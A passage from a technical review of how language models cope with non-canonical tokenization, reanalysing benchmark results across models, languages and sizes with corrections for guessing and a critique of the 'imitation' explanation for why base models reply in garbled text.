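corrected retention = 100 × (s − g) / (c − g).

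OLMo scores 77.0% on ARC-Challenge with canonical tokenization and 32.4% at character level, so its ordinary retention is 42%. Guessing would score 25%, so these scores are 52 and 7.4 points above guessing, and OLMo's corrected retention is 14%. The same correction only lowers Qwen's retention from 97% to 96%. The correction is larger when the loss is larger, so ordinary retention makes weak results look better and understates the gap between models.

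The next table applies the correction to Zheng and colleagues' reported scores on ten of the eleven multiple-choice benchmarks. It uses 50% as the guessing score for yes/no questions, which is too low if one answer is more common than the other.

| Model | Random, ordinary | Random, corrected | Character-level, ordinary | Character-level, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 93% | 84% | 89% | 75% |
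| Llama-3.1-8B | 84% | 70% | 75% | 56% |
| OLMo-2-7B | 70% | 47% | 56% | 21% |

At character level, OLMo keeps only about a fifth of its above-chance performance, and Llama keeps a little over half. Winograd alone lowers Qwen's last figure by ten points. Qwen scores 45.8% on that benchmark, which is below chance, so its corrected retention is negative even though its ordinary retention is 63%.

The table omits Winogrande, a harder benchmark of the same kind as Winograd, because Qwen's canonical score on it was 46.0%, below the 50% expected from guessing. This could be bad luck, or the model may sometimes have given answers that matched neither option. Either way, Qwen had no measured advantage over guessing to lose, so a figure corrected for guessing would be meaningless. The uncorrected figure is 43.0/46.0, or 93%, which is one of the better results included in Qwen's published average.

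Guessing almost never succeeds on benchmarks where the model writes its own answer, so the share of its score a model keeps needs no correction for chance. On GSM8K, one such benchmark, Qwen keeps 90% of its score when the text is tokenized character by character, Llama keeps 80% and OLMo keeps 52%.

Zheng and colleagues also conclude that stronger models tend to be more robust, because the three models rank in the same order by canonical accuracy as by retention. With only three models, the two rankings would match by chance one time in six. The ARC-Challenge scores are another reason not to rely on this pattern. Llama and OLMo have similar canonical scores, at 76.2% and 77.0%, but Llama is 21 points ahead at character level, so a good canonical score evidently doesn't guarantee that a model can read fragments.

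### Does finer splitting do more damage?

Random and character-level tokenization are only two points on a scale, so Zheng and colleagues used BPE-dropout, which skips each merge with probability p, to cover the rest. They raised p from 0.1 to 0.9 in steps of 0.1, grouped the resulting tokenizations by length ratio, and calculated average retention in each group.

Retention generally fell as the length ratio rose. Averaged over tasks, the trend was statistically significant by Kendall's τ (p = 0.003). Kendall's τ measures how far two rankings agree, so it doesn't show how steep the decline is.

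The trend could have more than one cause. A finer tokenization makes the sequence longer and also puts token boundaries in unfamiliar places, and BPE-dropout increases both together. At p = 0.1 most words keep their canonical tokenization, so a model may do well at a low length ratio because most of its input is tokenized normally.

In *Language Models are not Equally Robust to Non-Canonical Tokenization across Languages*, Ghosh and Jyothi (2026) tried to separate the effect of non-canonical tokenization from that of extra length. They repeated a test on ARC questions using only non-canonical tokenizations between 0.95 and 1.05 times the canonical length. This is possible because a boundary can move without adding a token. For "horseshoe", [horse, shoe] would have the same number of tokens as Gemma 2's canonical [horses, hoe], if both pieces are in the vocabulary.

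Most of the loss remained across the languages tested, so longer sequences can't be the main cause, and the unfamiliar boundaries must cause much of it. This doesn't contradict the trend Zheng and colleagues found, because BPE-dropout at a length ratio near 1 changes very few words, while another tokenization with a ratio of 1 can still have moved boundaries in a large share of its words.

### Short answers and multiple choice

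All three models kept more of their score when they wrote short answers than when they chose from a list. Zheng and colleagues report that, with character-level input, Qwen kept 92.7% of its score on short answers and 89.2% on multiple choice, Llama kept 82.7% and 76.8%, and OLMo kept 65.4% and 59.2%. The true difference must be larger, since guessing raises the multiple-choice figures. Corrected for guessing, Llama's multiple-choice retention is 56%.

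Ghosh and Jyothi report the opposite in experiments averaged over many languages, where the two short-answer benchmarks were more sensitive than the four multiple-choice ones. But they also use ratios that aren't corrected for guessing. With random tokenization, Llama's score fell by 24% and 28% on the short-answer benchmarks and by 20% to 26% on the multiple-choice ones. Subtracting the 25% that guessing would give from the multiple-choice scores raises those losses to between 29% and 42%, all larger than either short-answer loss.

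By the same calculation, Qwen3-8B, a newer Qwen model, loses roughly as much on multiple-choice benchmarks as on short-answer ones. For Google's Gemma-3-12B, the corrected multiple-choice losses range from 10% to 16%, compared with 8% and 15% for short answers. Most of the conflict between the two studies therefore seems to come from guessing.

Zheng and colleagues offer a guess about why performance holds up better on short-answer tests than on multiple-choice ones. A model writes canonical tokens, and each new token depends on everything before it, including the answer so far, so a model that answers at length soon has some canonical text to work with. If it begins by restating the problem, it produces canonical versions of the important words and no longer has to rely on the fragmented ones in the prompt. In the multiple-choice tests, the model was instructed to return only the answer,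 without reasoning, so it couldn't do this.

This is plausible, but they did not test it directly, and their scores give it mixed support. GSM8K should benefit most, since models normally write out several lines of working for mathematics problems. Yet retention on GSM8K was below the short-answer average for all three models, with both random and character-level input. Misreading may do more harm in mathematics, because one misread number can make the whole answer wrong. A better experiment would compare answers to the same questions with and without a restatement of the question.

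Steger and colleagues gave an eight-billion-parameter Llama model ten solved examples in canonical tokens before each question, and split only the final question, with three cuts per canonical token. The model's score fell from 78.2% to 73.8% on ARC-Easy, an easier set of science questions, and from 81.4% to 80.2% on PIQA, which tests practical physical knowledge. In the study by Zheng and colleagues, random tokenization lowered Llama's score by 12.6 points on each of these benchmarks.

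Nearby canonical text apparently isn't enough by itself to explain the smaller losses. When Steger and colleagues also split the questions in the examples, with one cut per token, scores on the split final questions rose slightly on five of six general benchmarks. The examples may instead have helped by showing the model what kind of answer to give. The scoring was also easier, since the model only had to give the right option a higher probability than the others and didn't have to write anything. The model's own answer may still help, because it can repeat the words of the actual question in a way that solved examples can't.

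Models usually write canonical tokens even when they read non-canonical ones. Geh and colleagues found that longer freely sampled outputs are less likely to be canonical throughout, but a single non-canonical token among several hundred is enough to make an output count as non-canonical. In the discussion below *weird re tokenization symmetries and compression research*, a commenter reports an informal count in which between 0% and 5% of output tokens were non-canonical, depending on the context, and close to none for English prompts. Unlike base models, instruction-tuned models don't copy the fragmented style of their prompts.

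### Newer models and closed ones

Qwen-2.5, Llama 3.1 and OLMo 2 all date from 2024. Ghosh and Jyothi included two 2025 models in their tests, Qwen3-8B and Gemma-3-12B, alongside Llama-3.1-8B. They re-tokenized the whole prompt, including the instruction and the answer options, but did not change the system prompt (the standing instructions that come before the user's text) or the model's special markers. They drew random tokenizations of the entire string, so their tokens can cross the boundaries between canonical tokens, unlike those of Zheng and colleagues.

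On the English ARC questions, Qwen3 stayed close to its accuracy with canonical tokenization at every level of splitting, so the strong result for Qwen-2.5 was not peculiar to that version, at least for English science questions. Two generations from one developer are still weak evidence that newer models in general handle re-tokenized text better. Gemma 3 was fairly stable in English under moderate splitting. Llama declined most steeply overall, although less in English than in several other languages.

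Ghosh and Jyothi also fitted a logistic regression to predict whether a model would answer an English question correctly in its non-canonical form. The strongest predictor by far was a correct answer to the canonical version, which multiplied the odds of success by about 31 (coefficient 3.42). Models were more likely to fail on questions whose canonical tokenization already had more tokens per word, so text with many rare or long words probably suffers more than a benchmark average would suggest.

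The largest model in these experiments has 14 billion parameters. It is hard to tell whether the results carry over to the big commercial systems, because users normally send text, which the provider's tokenizer turns into canonical tokens. The developer could easily run the test, and so could outsiders if the interface accepted token IDs. *weird re tokenization symmetries and compression research* points out that users can't set the tokenization of closed models, and leaves open whether frontier models are sensitive in the same way.

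There may be a partial way around the restriction, because a model also reads its own output. The commenter who counted non-canonical tokens asked Llama-3.2-1B to write "key" immediately followed by "board". In all eight answers that spelled "keyboard", the model wrote [key, board], although the canonical tokenization is a single token. A tester could ask a closed model to do this and then answer a question about the word in the same reply, but would need an interface that shows individual output tokens to confirm that it had worked. Even then, the method would cover only a few compound words, and the model would be reading fragments it had just generated, which is much easier than reading a whole exam question split into single letters.

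## How the loss depends on language, script and model size

Many English words have their own token because English makes up much of the text tokenizers learn their merges from. Ghosh and Jyothi tested whether models handle re-tokenized text equally well in languages without this advantage. They ran Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3-8B and Gemma-3-12B on six benchmarks in 27 languages, with five random seeds.

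Four of the benchmarks are multiple-choice: translations of ARC, HellaSwag and MMLU, and a reading test called Belebele. The other two require a written answer. MGSM contains translated GSM8K math problems, and in MLQA the model has to copy an answer out of a passage.

With random tokenization, Llama lost 23.8% of its canonical score on average, Qwen3 11.4% and Gemma 9.9%. With character-level tokenization, Llama lost 41.0%, Qwen3 16.1% and Gemma 20.9%.

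Ghosh and Jyothi call Qwen3 the most robust of the three models, although Gemma's average loss with random tokenization is smaller. The individual benchmarks partly support their ranking. Qwen3 lost less than Gemma on four of the six, and Gemma has the smaller average loss because of MGSM, where it lost 7.9% and Qwen3 lost 19.9%. Without MGSM, the averages would be 9.7% for Qwen3 and 10.3% for Gemma, a difference too small to rank them. The results with character-level input favor Qwen3 more clearly, as it lost less than Gemma on every benchmark except MGSM.

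### Which languages lose most

These averages combine languages with very different results. On the ARC questions, Qwen3 remained stable in French, Portuguese and Russian, as it did in English, but its accuracy fell more in Basque, Dutch and Hungarian. Gemma also tolerated moderate splitting in Spanish, German, French and Russian, but did much worse with finer splits in Dutch, Swedish, Croatian and Basque. Llama's accuracy dropped substantially in German, French and Portuguese.

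Qwen3 had little trouble with the same French questions, so French can't be inherently hard to read in fragments. Ghosh and Jyothi suggest that robustness increases with the amount of each language in the training data. That fits English and Basque, but it fits Dutch less well, since Dutch is fairly common on the web.

The loss is small for Chinese in both studies that include it. When Zheng and colleagues gave Qwen-2.5-7B Chinese questions split into single characters, its score fell from 77.8% to 74.2% on exam questions and from 78.8% to 76.8% on math problems. The same model lost 7.3 and 8.5 points on the corresponding English benchmarks. Splitting Chinese into characters is probably a much milder test than splitting English the same way, because a typical Chinese word has only one or two characters, and most characters have a meaning of their own, unlike most English letters.

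### Fragmentation rate

Ghosh and Jyothi argue that languages with a higher fragmentation rate, which is the average number of canonical tokens per word, are more sensitive to re-tokenization. A language in which most words are single tokens has a rate slightly above 1.

Their regression on the English ARC questions has counterparts for Basque, Italian and Chinese, all of the form:

log-odds of a correct answer after re-tokenization = a + b × (1 if the canonical answer was correct, otherwise 0) + c × (canonical tokens per word in the question).

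The b term accounts for question difficulty. For English, c is −1.11 (p = 0.021), so an extra token per word multiplies the odds of a correct answer by e^−1.11, or about 0.33. Few English questions differ by a full token per word, and a difference of 0.2 would multiply the odds by 0.80. The coefficient is −0.97 for Chinese but only −0.15 for Italian and −0.14 for Basque, where an extra token per word lowers the odds by about 13%.

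The coefficients all have the expected sign, but each regression compares questions within one language. The regressions can show that an English question full of rare words is riskier than a plain one, but they can't support the more interesting claim that the loss is larger in Basque than in English because Basque words have more tokens.

The Chinese figure is also hard to interpret because Chinese has no spaces between words. If Ghosh and Jyothi divided the text at spaces, their "words" would be whole clauses or sentences. *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space* (2026), which compares a model's internal representation of its assistant role in 30 languages, treats tokens per word as undefined for Chinese, Japanese, Thai and Burmese, and uses tokens per character instead.

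A larger difficulty is that fragmentation goes together with scarce training data. A language that is rare in the corpus gets fewer merges, and the model also trains on less of it. The same problem affects *The Token Tax* (2025), which measured accuracy with canonical tokenization. Across ten models and five subjects, languages with more tokens per word had lower scores in all 50 regressions, 24 of them statistically significant, but the paper notes that the amount of training data probably explains part of this.

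*The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space* included both fragmentation and a language's share of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, in one regression, which helps separate their effects. Common Crawl share still predicted both of the paper's measures, while fragmentation had no significant effect on one and a weaker association with the other. Neither measure involves re-tokenized input, so the result doesn't settle the question here, but it is a reason to doubt that fragmentation explains most of the difference between languages. Ghosh and Jyothi acknowledge that their own analysis doesn't isolate the causes.

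### Languages with almost nothing left to split

Ghosh and Jyothi left nine languages out of their main analysis: Armenian, Bengali, Gujarati, Kannada, Malayalam, Marathi, Nepali, Tamil and Telugu. Qwen3's canonical tokenization of these languages is already almost character-level, so there are few other ways to split them. By their count, a typical Gujarati sentence has about 13 tokenizations in Qwen3's vocabulary and about 10⁶⁰ in Gemma's. Many Armenian sentences have only one tokenization in Qwen3's vocabulary. The loss on those sentences would be zero, which would make the model look perfectly robust, but only because there is no other tokenization to test. The loss therefore can't keep rising indefinitely as the canonical tokenization becomes more fragmented.

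They report ARC results separately for seven of the nine. Averaged over these seven, Qwen3's accuracy fell from 47.8% to 43.5% with random tokenization and to 43.6% with character-level tokenization. Gemma's tokenizer leaves much more room for change, and its accuracy fell from 53.9% to 46.3% with random tokenization and to 40.9% at character level.

The paper describes Qwen3's differences as minor, which is true in percentage points. But a small point loss is easy to mistake for robustness when a model barely knows the language. Guessing would score 25% on these questions, so Qwen3 started only 22.8 points above chance. Random tokenization removed about 19% of that margin, compared with about 12% in the main analysis. In Tamil, Qwen3 fell from 36.1% to 31.4%, losing over two-fifths of its margin above chance.

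### Controlling for length

Ghosh and Jyothi report scores by language for the ARC test they restricted to length ratios between 0.95 and 1.05. The canonical scores average 78.275%, exactly Qwen3's average in the main experiment, so this control appears to cover only that model. The table gives some of the results. A dash means they report no score for tokenizations in that range.

| Language | Canonical score (%) | Length ratio 0.95–1.00 | Length ratio 1.00–1.05 |
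|---|---|---|---|
| English | 88.0 | – | 87.9 |
| French | 80.9 | – | 81.3 |
| Chinese | 86.9 | 87.4 | 86.7 |
| German | 83.0 | 76.7 | 81.5 |
| Croatian | 77.3 | 67.8 | 74.2 |
| Arabic | 78.3 | 74.7 | 73.0 |
| Hungarian | 78.9 | 73.3 | 71.1 |
| Basque | 45.6 | 40.8 | 41.1 |

A little over two-fifths of Qwen3's loss from unrestricted random tokenization remains when the text is hardly any longer. Over all 24 languages in the control, the average score at ratios of 1.00 to 1.05 is 75.5%, a loss of 2.8 points, compared with 6.5 points under unrestricted random tokenization. These numbers don't quite support Ghosh and Jyothi's statement that the performance gap "largely persists".

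This doesn't show that length causes the rest of the loss. An English word that is already one token can only be split, which adds tokens, so most English words must stay unchanged to keep the length constant. English loses 0.1 points in this test, probably because the text has barely changed. Hungarian words more often have several tokens, whose boundaries can move without adding any, and Hungarian loses 7.8 points. Nepali, which was excluded from the main analysis but is in the control, is an even clearer case, losing 6.8 points with its length held almost constant and 7.6 without the restriction.

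Extra length can't explain any damage done by tokenizations that were no longer than the canonical one. In the 12 languages that had them, these tokenizations lowered scores by 4.0 points on average, compared with 3.0 points for the slightly longer ones in the same languages. These figures are rough because the canonical scores seem to cover all 1,000 questions, while only some questions had a suitable tokenization of this kind. Serbian's score of 81.25%, for instance, isn't possible on 1,000 questions. Still, moving token boundaries clearly does harm by itself in languages with many boundaries to move. How much harm the extra length does is unknown, because no test has changed the length while holding the number of altered words constant.

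### Finding translations

All of these benchmarks require the model to produce an answer, so a low score could come from misreading the question or from answering badly. Ghosh and Jyothi also ran a test that needs no answer. They used FLORES-200, a collection of the same sentences in about 200 languages, and took the hidden state of each sentence's last token at the final layer as a summary of the sentence. For a sentence with vector x, they then searched the target language for the vector y with the highest cosine similarity,

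sim(x, y) = x·y / (‖x‖ ‖y‖),

and counted how often this was the correct translation.

Canonical tokenization gave the highest accuracy in all three models. Re-tokenizing a sentence therefore changes the model's internal representation of it enough to affect which translation is nearest, before the model generates any text. Thai was the most sensitive language, while Chinese, Japanese and Korean were generally less affected by character-level input. Thai and Japanese are both written without spaces between words, so the lack of spaces can't explain Thai's greater sensitivity.

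The European languages with the most training data had the largest drops in accuracy, which seems to contradict the ARC results, but they also had the highest accuracy to start with. Yoruba scored poorly under every tokenization, so its accuracy could not fall much.

The last token's hidden state is also a questionable summary of a sentence, because training optimises it for predicting the next token. Gemma had the highest score with canonical tokenization on all six benchmarks but the worst results in this test, so the test evidently doesn't measure comprehension very well. It shows that the representations change, but not how much meaning the model loses.

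### Why written answers suffer more outside English

Guessing explains much of why Ghosh and Jyothi, unlike Zheng and colleagues, found larger losses on short-answer questions than on multiple-choice ones. Even without correcting for guessing, Gemma doesn't show this pattern at character level, where it lost 17.6% and 15.7% on the two short-answer benchmarks and between 18.7% and 27.3% on the multiple-choice ones.

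The difference between English and the other languages still seems real. Both studies tested Llama-3.1-8B, so its losses with random tokenization can be compared on similar tasks.

| Type of task | English benchmark | Loss | Multilingual benchmark | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multiple choice | ARC-Challenge | 18.5% | Multi-ARC | 24.3% |
| Multiple choice | HellaSwag | 20.7% | Multi-HellaSwag | 25.8% |
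| Multiple choice | MMLU | 17.0% | Global-MMLU-Lite | 20.4% |
| Short answer | GSM8K | 14.3% | MGSM | 27.5% |
| Short answer | DROP | 0.7% | MLQA | 24.4% |

The multiple-choice losses grow by a few percentage points, while the loss on math problems nearly doubles and the loss on passage questions rises from almost nothing to a quarter. The samplers also differ, but a harsher sampler should affect multiple-choice questions as well as math problems and passage questions.

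A possible reason is that in MLQA the model must write out its answer using words from the fragmented passage, and a misspelled name may count as wrong. A model choosing between A, B, C and D can answer with only a rough idea of the text. Reproducing words is presumably harder in languages the model writes less well. DROP and MLQA are different enough that this is only a guess, and a fair test would use translations of the same questions in both formats.

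### Larger models of the same family

Ghosh and Jyothi compared Qwen3 at 4, 8 and 14 billion parameters. As model size increased, the loss from random tokenization fell from 14.6% to 12.0% to 10.8% on MLQA, and from 21.1% to 19.9% to 16.2% on MGSM. The larger drop came between 4B and 8B on MLQA but between 8B and 14B on MGSM, so their conclusion that most of the improvement comes between 4B and 8B holds for MLQA but not for MGSM. Canonical accuracy on MGSM stayed between 44% and 46% at all three sizes, so robustness can improve on a task without the model getting better at it.

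The 4B model's multiple-choice results have to be left out. It often did not reply with a single letter as instructed, scoring 38.3% on ARC with canonical tokenization, and its score rose by 28% when the prompt was re-tokenized. Between the 8B and 14B models, the loss fell from 8.5% to 7.2% on ARC and from 9.0% to 7.5% on the MMLU questions.

Model size has a much larger effect among small models on English text. *Word Recovery in Large Language Models Enables Character-Level Tokenization Robustness* (Yang, Yang et al., 2026) tested seven instruction-tuned models on ARC-Easy with character-level input. The last column shows how much of each model's score above the 25% guessing level remained.

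| Model | Canonical | Character-level | Points lost | Above-chance score kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 89.6 | 65.1 | 24.5 | 62% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 92.3 | 85.6 | 6.7 | 90% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 95.6 | 93.3 | 2.3 | 97% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 87.0 | 53.3 | 33.7 | 46% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 96.8 | 93.3 | 3.5 | 95% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 88.6 | 52.8 | 35.8 | 44% |
| Mistral-7B (v0.1) | 83.5 | 25.1 | 58.4 | 0% |

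In both the Qwen and Gemma families, the larger model loses far less accuracy. The 1.5B Qwen model answers nearly 90% of the questions correctly in canonical form, so its weakness is specific to the fragmented version.

Steger and colleagues also found a smaller loss in a larger model. On questions about the letters in words, a one-billion-parameter Llama model lost 29.8% with re-tokenized input, while an eight-billion-parameter one lost about 14%. The comparison is rough, because they fine-tuned the smaller model but only showed examples to the larger one, and the tokenizations came from different samplers.

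### Size, training data or family

Size can't explain the differences between model families. Mistral-7B scored no better than guessing, while a Qwen model of the same size lost almost nothing. In the study by Zheng and colleagues, OLMo-2-7B scored 36.4% on ARC-Easy with character-level tokenization, keeping 19% of its margin above chance. Qwen2.5-1.5B kept far more than Mistral-7B or OLMo-2-7B, with less than a quarter of the parameters.

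Yang and colleagues examined whether architecture explains why some model families are more robust than others. Some models use the same vectors to read and predict tokens, while others learn two separate sets. The two smaller Qwen models share their vectors and the 7B model doesn't, but robustness rises with size across all three. Mistral-7B limits how far back each token can attend, but this gave it no advantage. The researchers conclude that no single feature they tested accounts for the differences.

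Training is a more likely explanation, but the direct evidence is old. *Bring Your Own Data! Self-Supervised Evaluation for Large Language Models* (2023) split text after every fifth character and measured how much this changed the output of models such as GPT-2 and Pythia. Models trained with more computation were less sensitive. Training computation grows with both model size and the amount of training text, so this trend doesn't separate their effects. Instruction tuning had no consistent effect on sensitivity.

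Altıntaş, Ehghaghi and colleagues (2025) conclude in *TokSuite* that tokenizer design matters more for robustness than the number of parameters or the length of training. They trained 14 models with the same architecture, data sources and starting values but different tokenizers, and tested them on typos, unusual characters and other changes that users make to text. The differences in robustness persisted across model sizes. However, a typo changes the string itself, which re-tokenization does not, so a model might handle re-tokenized text well and typos badly. Their results limit how far the size trend generalises to messy text, but don't contradict the figures for Qwen and Gemma.

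Model families differ in training data, tokenizer and instruction tuning all at once, so comparing them cannot isolate the effect of any one. The 14 public models from Altıntaş and colleagues differ only in their tokenizers, so researchers could measure the tokenizer's contribution by giving them correctly spelled text in non-canonical tokens. Measuring the contribution of training data would take a similar set of models that share a tokenizer and differ only in how much of each language they were trained on.

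## Why base models understand re-tokenized text but answer it badly

All the models in the English and multilingual benchmark tests were instruction-tuned. Base models, which have only learned to continue text, respond very differently to re-tokenized prompts. Zheng and colleagues gave a base model a prompt split into single characters, in which someone said they like to host guests at home and asked for a recipe for canjeero, a Somali flatbread. The reply began "I aam glade tio hear", included "haviin gauests at your hoome" and ended up repeating "tio keeep".

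The reply is badly spelled but on topic. It rewords the prompt rather than copying it, using "enjoy" for "like" and "haviin gauests" for "host guests". The base model evidently picked up some of the prompt's meaning but couldn't write a proper answer.

### When fluent answers appear in training

Zheng and colleagues looked for the point in training where this changes. They used two model families, OLMo 2 and Tülu 3, whose developer publishes a version after each training stage. (Tülu 3 starts from Meta's Llama 3.1 base model.) After pretraining comes supervised fine-tuning, which trains the model to reproduce good responses to instructions. Direct preference optimisation then uses pairs of responses to make the preferred one more likely. The last published version is the finished assistant.

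Every version answered the open-ended AlpacaEval requests, tokenized character by character. Base models have no chat format, so the researchers put each request after "Question:" and ended the prompt with "Answer:".

Three metrics measure the quality of the replies. The spelling score is the proportion of words that appear in a list of the 10,000 most common English words. The grammar score is 1 minus the number of errors per word that an automatic checker finds. The win rate comes from the usual AlpacaEval comparison with the reply to the canonical prompt.

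The base models scored at most 0.317 on spelling and 0.260 on grammar. The later versions did much better on all three measures, and most of the improvement came with supervised fine-tuning.

The spelling score is crude because it counts correct but uncommon words as mistakes. "Canjeero" is surely not on the list, so even a perfect reply would usually score below 1. The grammar score partly depends on the spelling score, because any reply that scores below 0.5 for spelling automatically gets 0 for grammar. Zheng and colleagues added this rule because a reply that repeats one letter, or just counts upwards, contains no grammatical errors for the checker to find.

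Under this rule, and because no reply can score above 1 for grammar, an average grammar score of 0.260 means that at least 26% of that model's replies passed the spelling threshold. Base models therefore sometimes write mostly real words after a character-level prompt, though they usually don't.

Base models also generally write worse answers than assistants do, whatever the tokenization. The win rate accounts for this because it compares replies to the two versions of the prompt.

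### Which part of fine-tuning matters

Supervised fine-tuning differs from pretraining in several ways. To find out which ones matter, Zheng and colleagues fine-tuned a small base model, Llama-3.2-1B, several times on the same instruction data, changing one feature of the procedure each time. They tested each resulting model with character-level prompts.

| Training procedure | What it changes | Replies to character-level prompts |
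|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | Nothing | Fluent (spelling 0.786) |
| Loss over the full sequence | The model also learns to predict the instruction | Fluent |
| Question-answer template | "Question:" and "Answer:" replace the chat markers | Fluent |
| No template | The response follows the instruction directly | Garbled (spelling 0.070) |
| No instruction | The first part of the response takes the instruction's place | Garbled (spelling 0.181) |

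Fine-tuning normally computes the loss (the prediction error that training reduces) only on the response, whereas pretraining computes it on all the text. Computing it on the instruction too made fine-tuning more like pretraining, but the model still answered fluently. The benefit of fine-tuning therefore doesn't depend on leaving the instruction out of the loss.

The question-answer template tests whether the chat markers themselves matter, meaning the special tokens that show where the user's turn ends and the assistant's begins. Plain-word labels worked too. However, the base models in the comparison of training stages had the same kind of template in their prompts and still wrote gibberish. The labels are evidently not enough if the model hasn't learned from fine-tuning what kind of text follows them.

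With no template, the spelling score fell to 0.070. Failure to detect where the instruction ended probably doesn't explain this drop by itself. A model with only that problem should have continued the instruction, and if it had done so in normal English, most of the words would have been on the list.

The last procedure keeps the chat template but removes the change of speaker. Zheng and colleagues threw away the instructions and cut each response in two. They put the first part, as long as the instruction it replaced, in the user's turn and the rest in the assistant's. In one example, the marker for the assistant's turn comes in the middle of a sports commentator's speech. The resulting model scored 0.181 on spelling and 0.158 on grammar.

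Its replies seem to have been either fairly good or very bad. By the same reasoning as before, at least 15.8% of them passed the spelling threshold of 0.5, and these account for at least 0.079 of the 0.181 average. The remaining replies therefore averaged at most 12% common words.

Zheng and colleagues conclude that the prompt and the reply have to be separate turns, with a template to mark the boundary. The evidence for needing a template is fairly clean, but the evidence for needing separate turns is weaker, because the last procedure changed the kind of prompt as well as the speaker. The model never saw a question during fine-tuning, and its test prompts were the openings of answers, such as "Sure, here's a recipe for Kubdari", instead of requests. A model is likely to continue an unfinished text in the same style.

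All these results come from one model with a billion parameters and one dataset. A gap as large as 0.786 versus 0.070 is unlikely to come from chance in one training run. But a larger model might well manage without a template, since it could more easily work out where an instruction ends.

### The imitation explanation

Zheng and colleagues propose that both base and instruction-tuned models understand re-tokenized text but process it as if it were full of spelling mistakes. A base model has learned to continue a text in the same style, so it makes spelling mistakes too, whereas an instruction-tuned model has learned to write good English however badly the user writes.

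This fits the fine-tuning experiments. In ordinary instruction data, the response is fluent and doesn't share the instruction's style, so a model learns to change style when the response begins. When the instruction and response turns both come from the same original response, they share a style, so the model learns to continue it.

A model might also associate small tokens with bad spelling, because a typo usually breaks a common word into pieces. *Investigating Neurons and Heads in Transformer-based LLMs for Typographical Errors* (Tsuji, Hiraoka and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of "young", which is one token, and "youneg", which becomes "you" and "neg". In ordinary training text, a run of short fragments in place of common words is therefore often a sign of misspelling. Rare names and foreign words also produce fragments, but not in every word of a simple English sentence.

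A commenter on *weird re tokenization symmetries and compression research* points out that models have to learn to understand misspelled words anyway, because people don't always correct their typos. If a model does treat split words as misspelled ones, it can use the same ability to read them.

### Repeating words and finding misspellings

Zheng and colleagues tested their explanation with two short tasks, each using 500 common English words. The models were Llama-3.1-8B and its instruction-tuned version.

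In the first task, Word Repeat, the model had to repeat a word that it received letter by letter. The prompt included an instruction to correct any typos and one solved example in canonical tokens. The base model did about as well as the tuned model, with 90.8% right compared to 92.0%. The difference is six words out of 500, which could easily be chance.

This is good evidence that base models can recover the string from its letters, but "understanding" is a stronger claim. A model could also answer correctly by copying the letters one by one, and it needs to recognise the word only if it replies in canonical tokens. Only that one word was split, whereas the AlpacaEval prompts consisted entirely of single characters. The canjeero reply is better evidence of understanding, because the base model rephrased a request it had received wholly in letters. But it is only one example, which Zheng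 and colleagues chose to illustrate that garbled replies sometimes reflect the prompt.

The second task, Identifying Misspellings, asks which of two words is misspelled. One is a misspelling in canonical tokens, such as "farme", and the other is the correctly spelled word, such as "farmer", split into single letters. The researchers made the misspellings by adding, removing or replacing one random character. Each question came after ten solved examples.

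The base model scored 48.2% and the tuned model 55.8%, compared with 50% for guessing. Zheng and colleagues describe both scores as random. They conclude that neither model can tell a split word from a misspelled one, and that the tuned model therefore gives fluent answers to instructions it interprets as heavily misspelled.

The tuned model did slightly better than "random", answering 279 of the 500 questions correctly (55.8%). The standard error for guessing on 500 questions is √(0.5 × 0.5 / 500), or about 2.2 percentage points, so its score is 2.6 standard errors above chance. Guessing would produce a score that far from 50% only about 1% of the time. The effect is still small, about equivalent to answering 12% of the questions reliably and guessing the rest.

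### What a score of 50% can mean

The greater difficulty is that a score of 50% doesn't show that a model treats the split word as misspelled. It would score 50% if it treated both words as misspelled, but also if it treated neither as misspelled, couldn't do the task, or usually answered with the same letter. If it treated the split word as much more badly misspelled than "farme", as one might expect when every letter is separate, it should have chosen the split word most of the time and scored well below 50%.

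The split word may not be what makes the task difficult. A model that receives "farmer" as six single-letter tokens can read the spelling from the input. To notice that "farme" is wrong, the model has to know how the tokens in "farme" are spelled, so the canonical option could be harder to judge.

Testing the models with both words in canonical tokens would show how well they can normally spot a misspelling. If the base model still scored about 50%, its result on the original task would mean very little. A second test could show the same correctly spelled word twice, once in canonical tokens and once split into individual letters, and ask which looks misspelled. A model that mistakes split words for misspellings should choose the split version nearly every time.

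One version of the abstract reads "We show" that both kinds of model grasp the meaning and perceive misspellings, while the version in the NeurIPS 2025 proceedings reads "We provide evidence". The weaker wording suits these two tasks better, particularly for the claim about misspellings.

### Neurons that respond to typos

Tsuji and colleagues compared how the network internally processes misspelled words and split words. The model had to name a word from its definition, such as "cygnet" from "a young swan", and they kept only definitions it could already solve. They made two altered versions of each definition. The first had a random letter or digit inserted in an important word, as in "youneg". The second kept the correct spelling but split the word so that the definition had as many tokens as the misspelled version. For example, "young" might become "y" and "oung".

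They then looked for neurons that were more active for typos than for either of the other versions. A neuron here is one output of the activation function in a network's feed-forward layers, which process each token position separately. Its score was

Δ = average activation with typos − the larger of (average activation with clean text, average activation with split text).

If a network responded to split words exactly as it does to misspelled ones, no neuron would score above zero. In models from the Gemma 2, Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 families, Tsuji and colleagues found a few neurons that scored much higher than the rest, and they called the top 0.5% "typo neurons". Any ranking has a top 0.5%, so the label alone is little evidence that these neurons matter. Testing that requires removing them and measuring how the model's behavior changes.

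Tsuji and colleagues identified the neurons from 100 definitions and set their outputs to zero on 4,900 others. In the two-billion-parameter Gemma 2 model, accuracy on definitions with one typo fell from 86% to 73%, whereas zeroing the same number of random neurons gave 87%. But accuracy on definitions with no typo fell further, from 100% to 84%. In the largest Gemma 2 model, accuracy fell four points both with and without the typo. They therefore suggest that these neurons also process grammar or word structure more generally.

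The experiment is therefore modest evidence that networks can distinguish split words from misspelled ones. Some neurons respond differently to the two, but they aren't dedicated typo detectors, and a difference in activation may not affect how the model answers questions about spelling. Splitting one word in two is also a much smaller change than splitting a whole prompt into letters, and a prompt split that way may resemble misspelled text more closely.

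### Copying mistakes or copying short tokens

The base model's bad spelling might have a simpler cause than an inference that the prompt contains mistakes. The prompt consists of single-character tokens, so the model may just predict more short tokens. It would then have to spell out its answer a letter or two at a time, which it rarely did in training. Doubled letters, as in "keeep" and "hoome", look like errors from losing track of which letter comes next, and the prompt had no such doubled letters to imitate.

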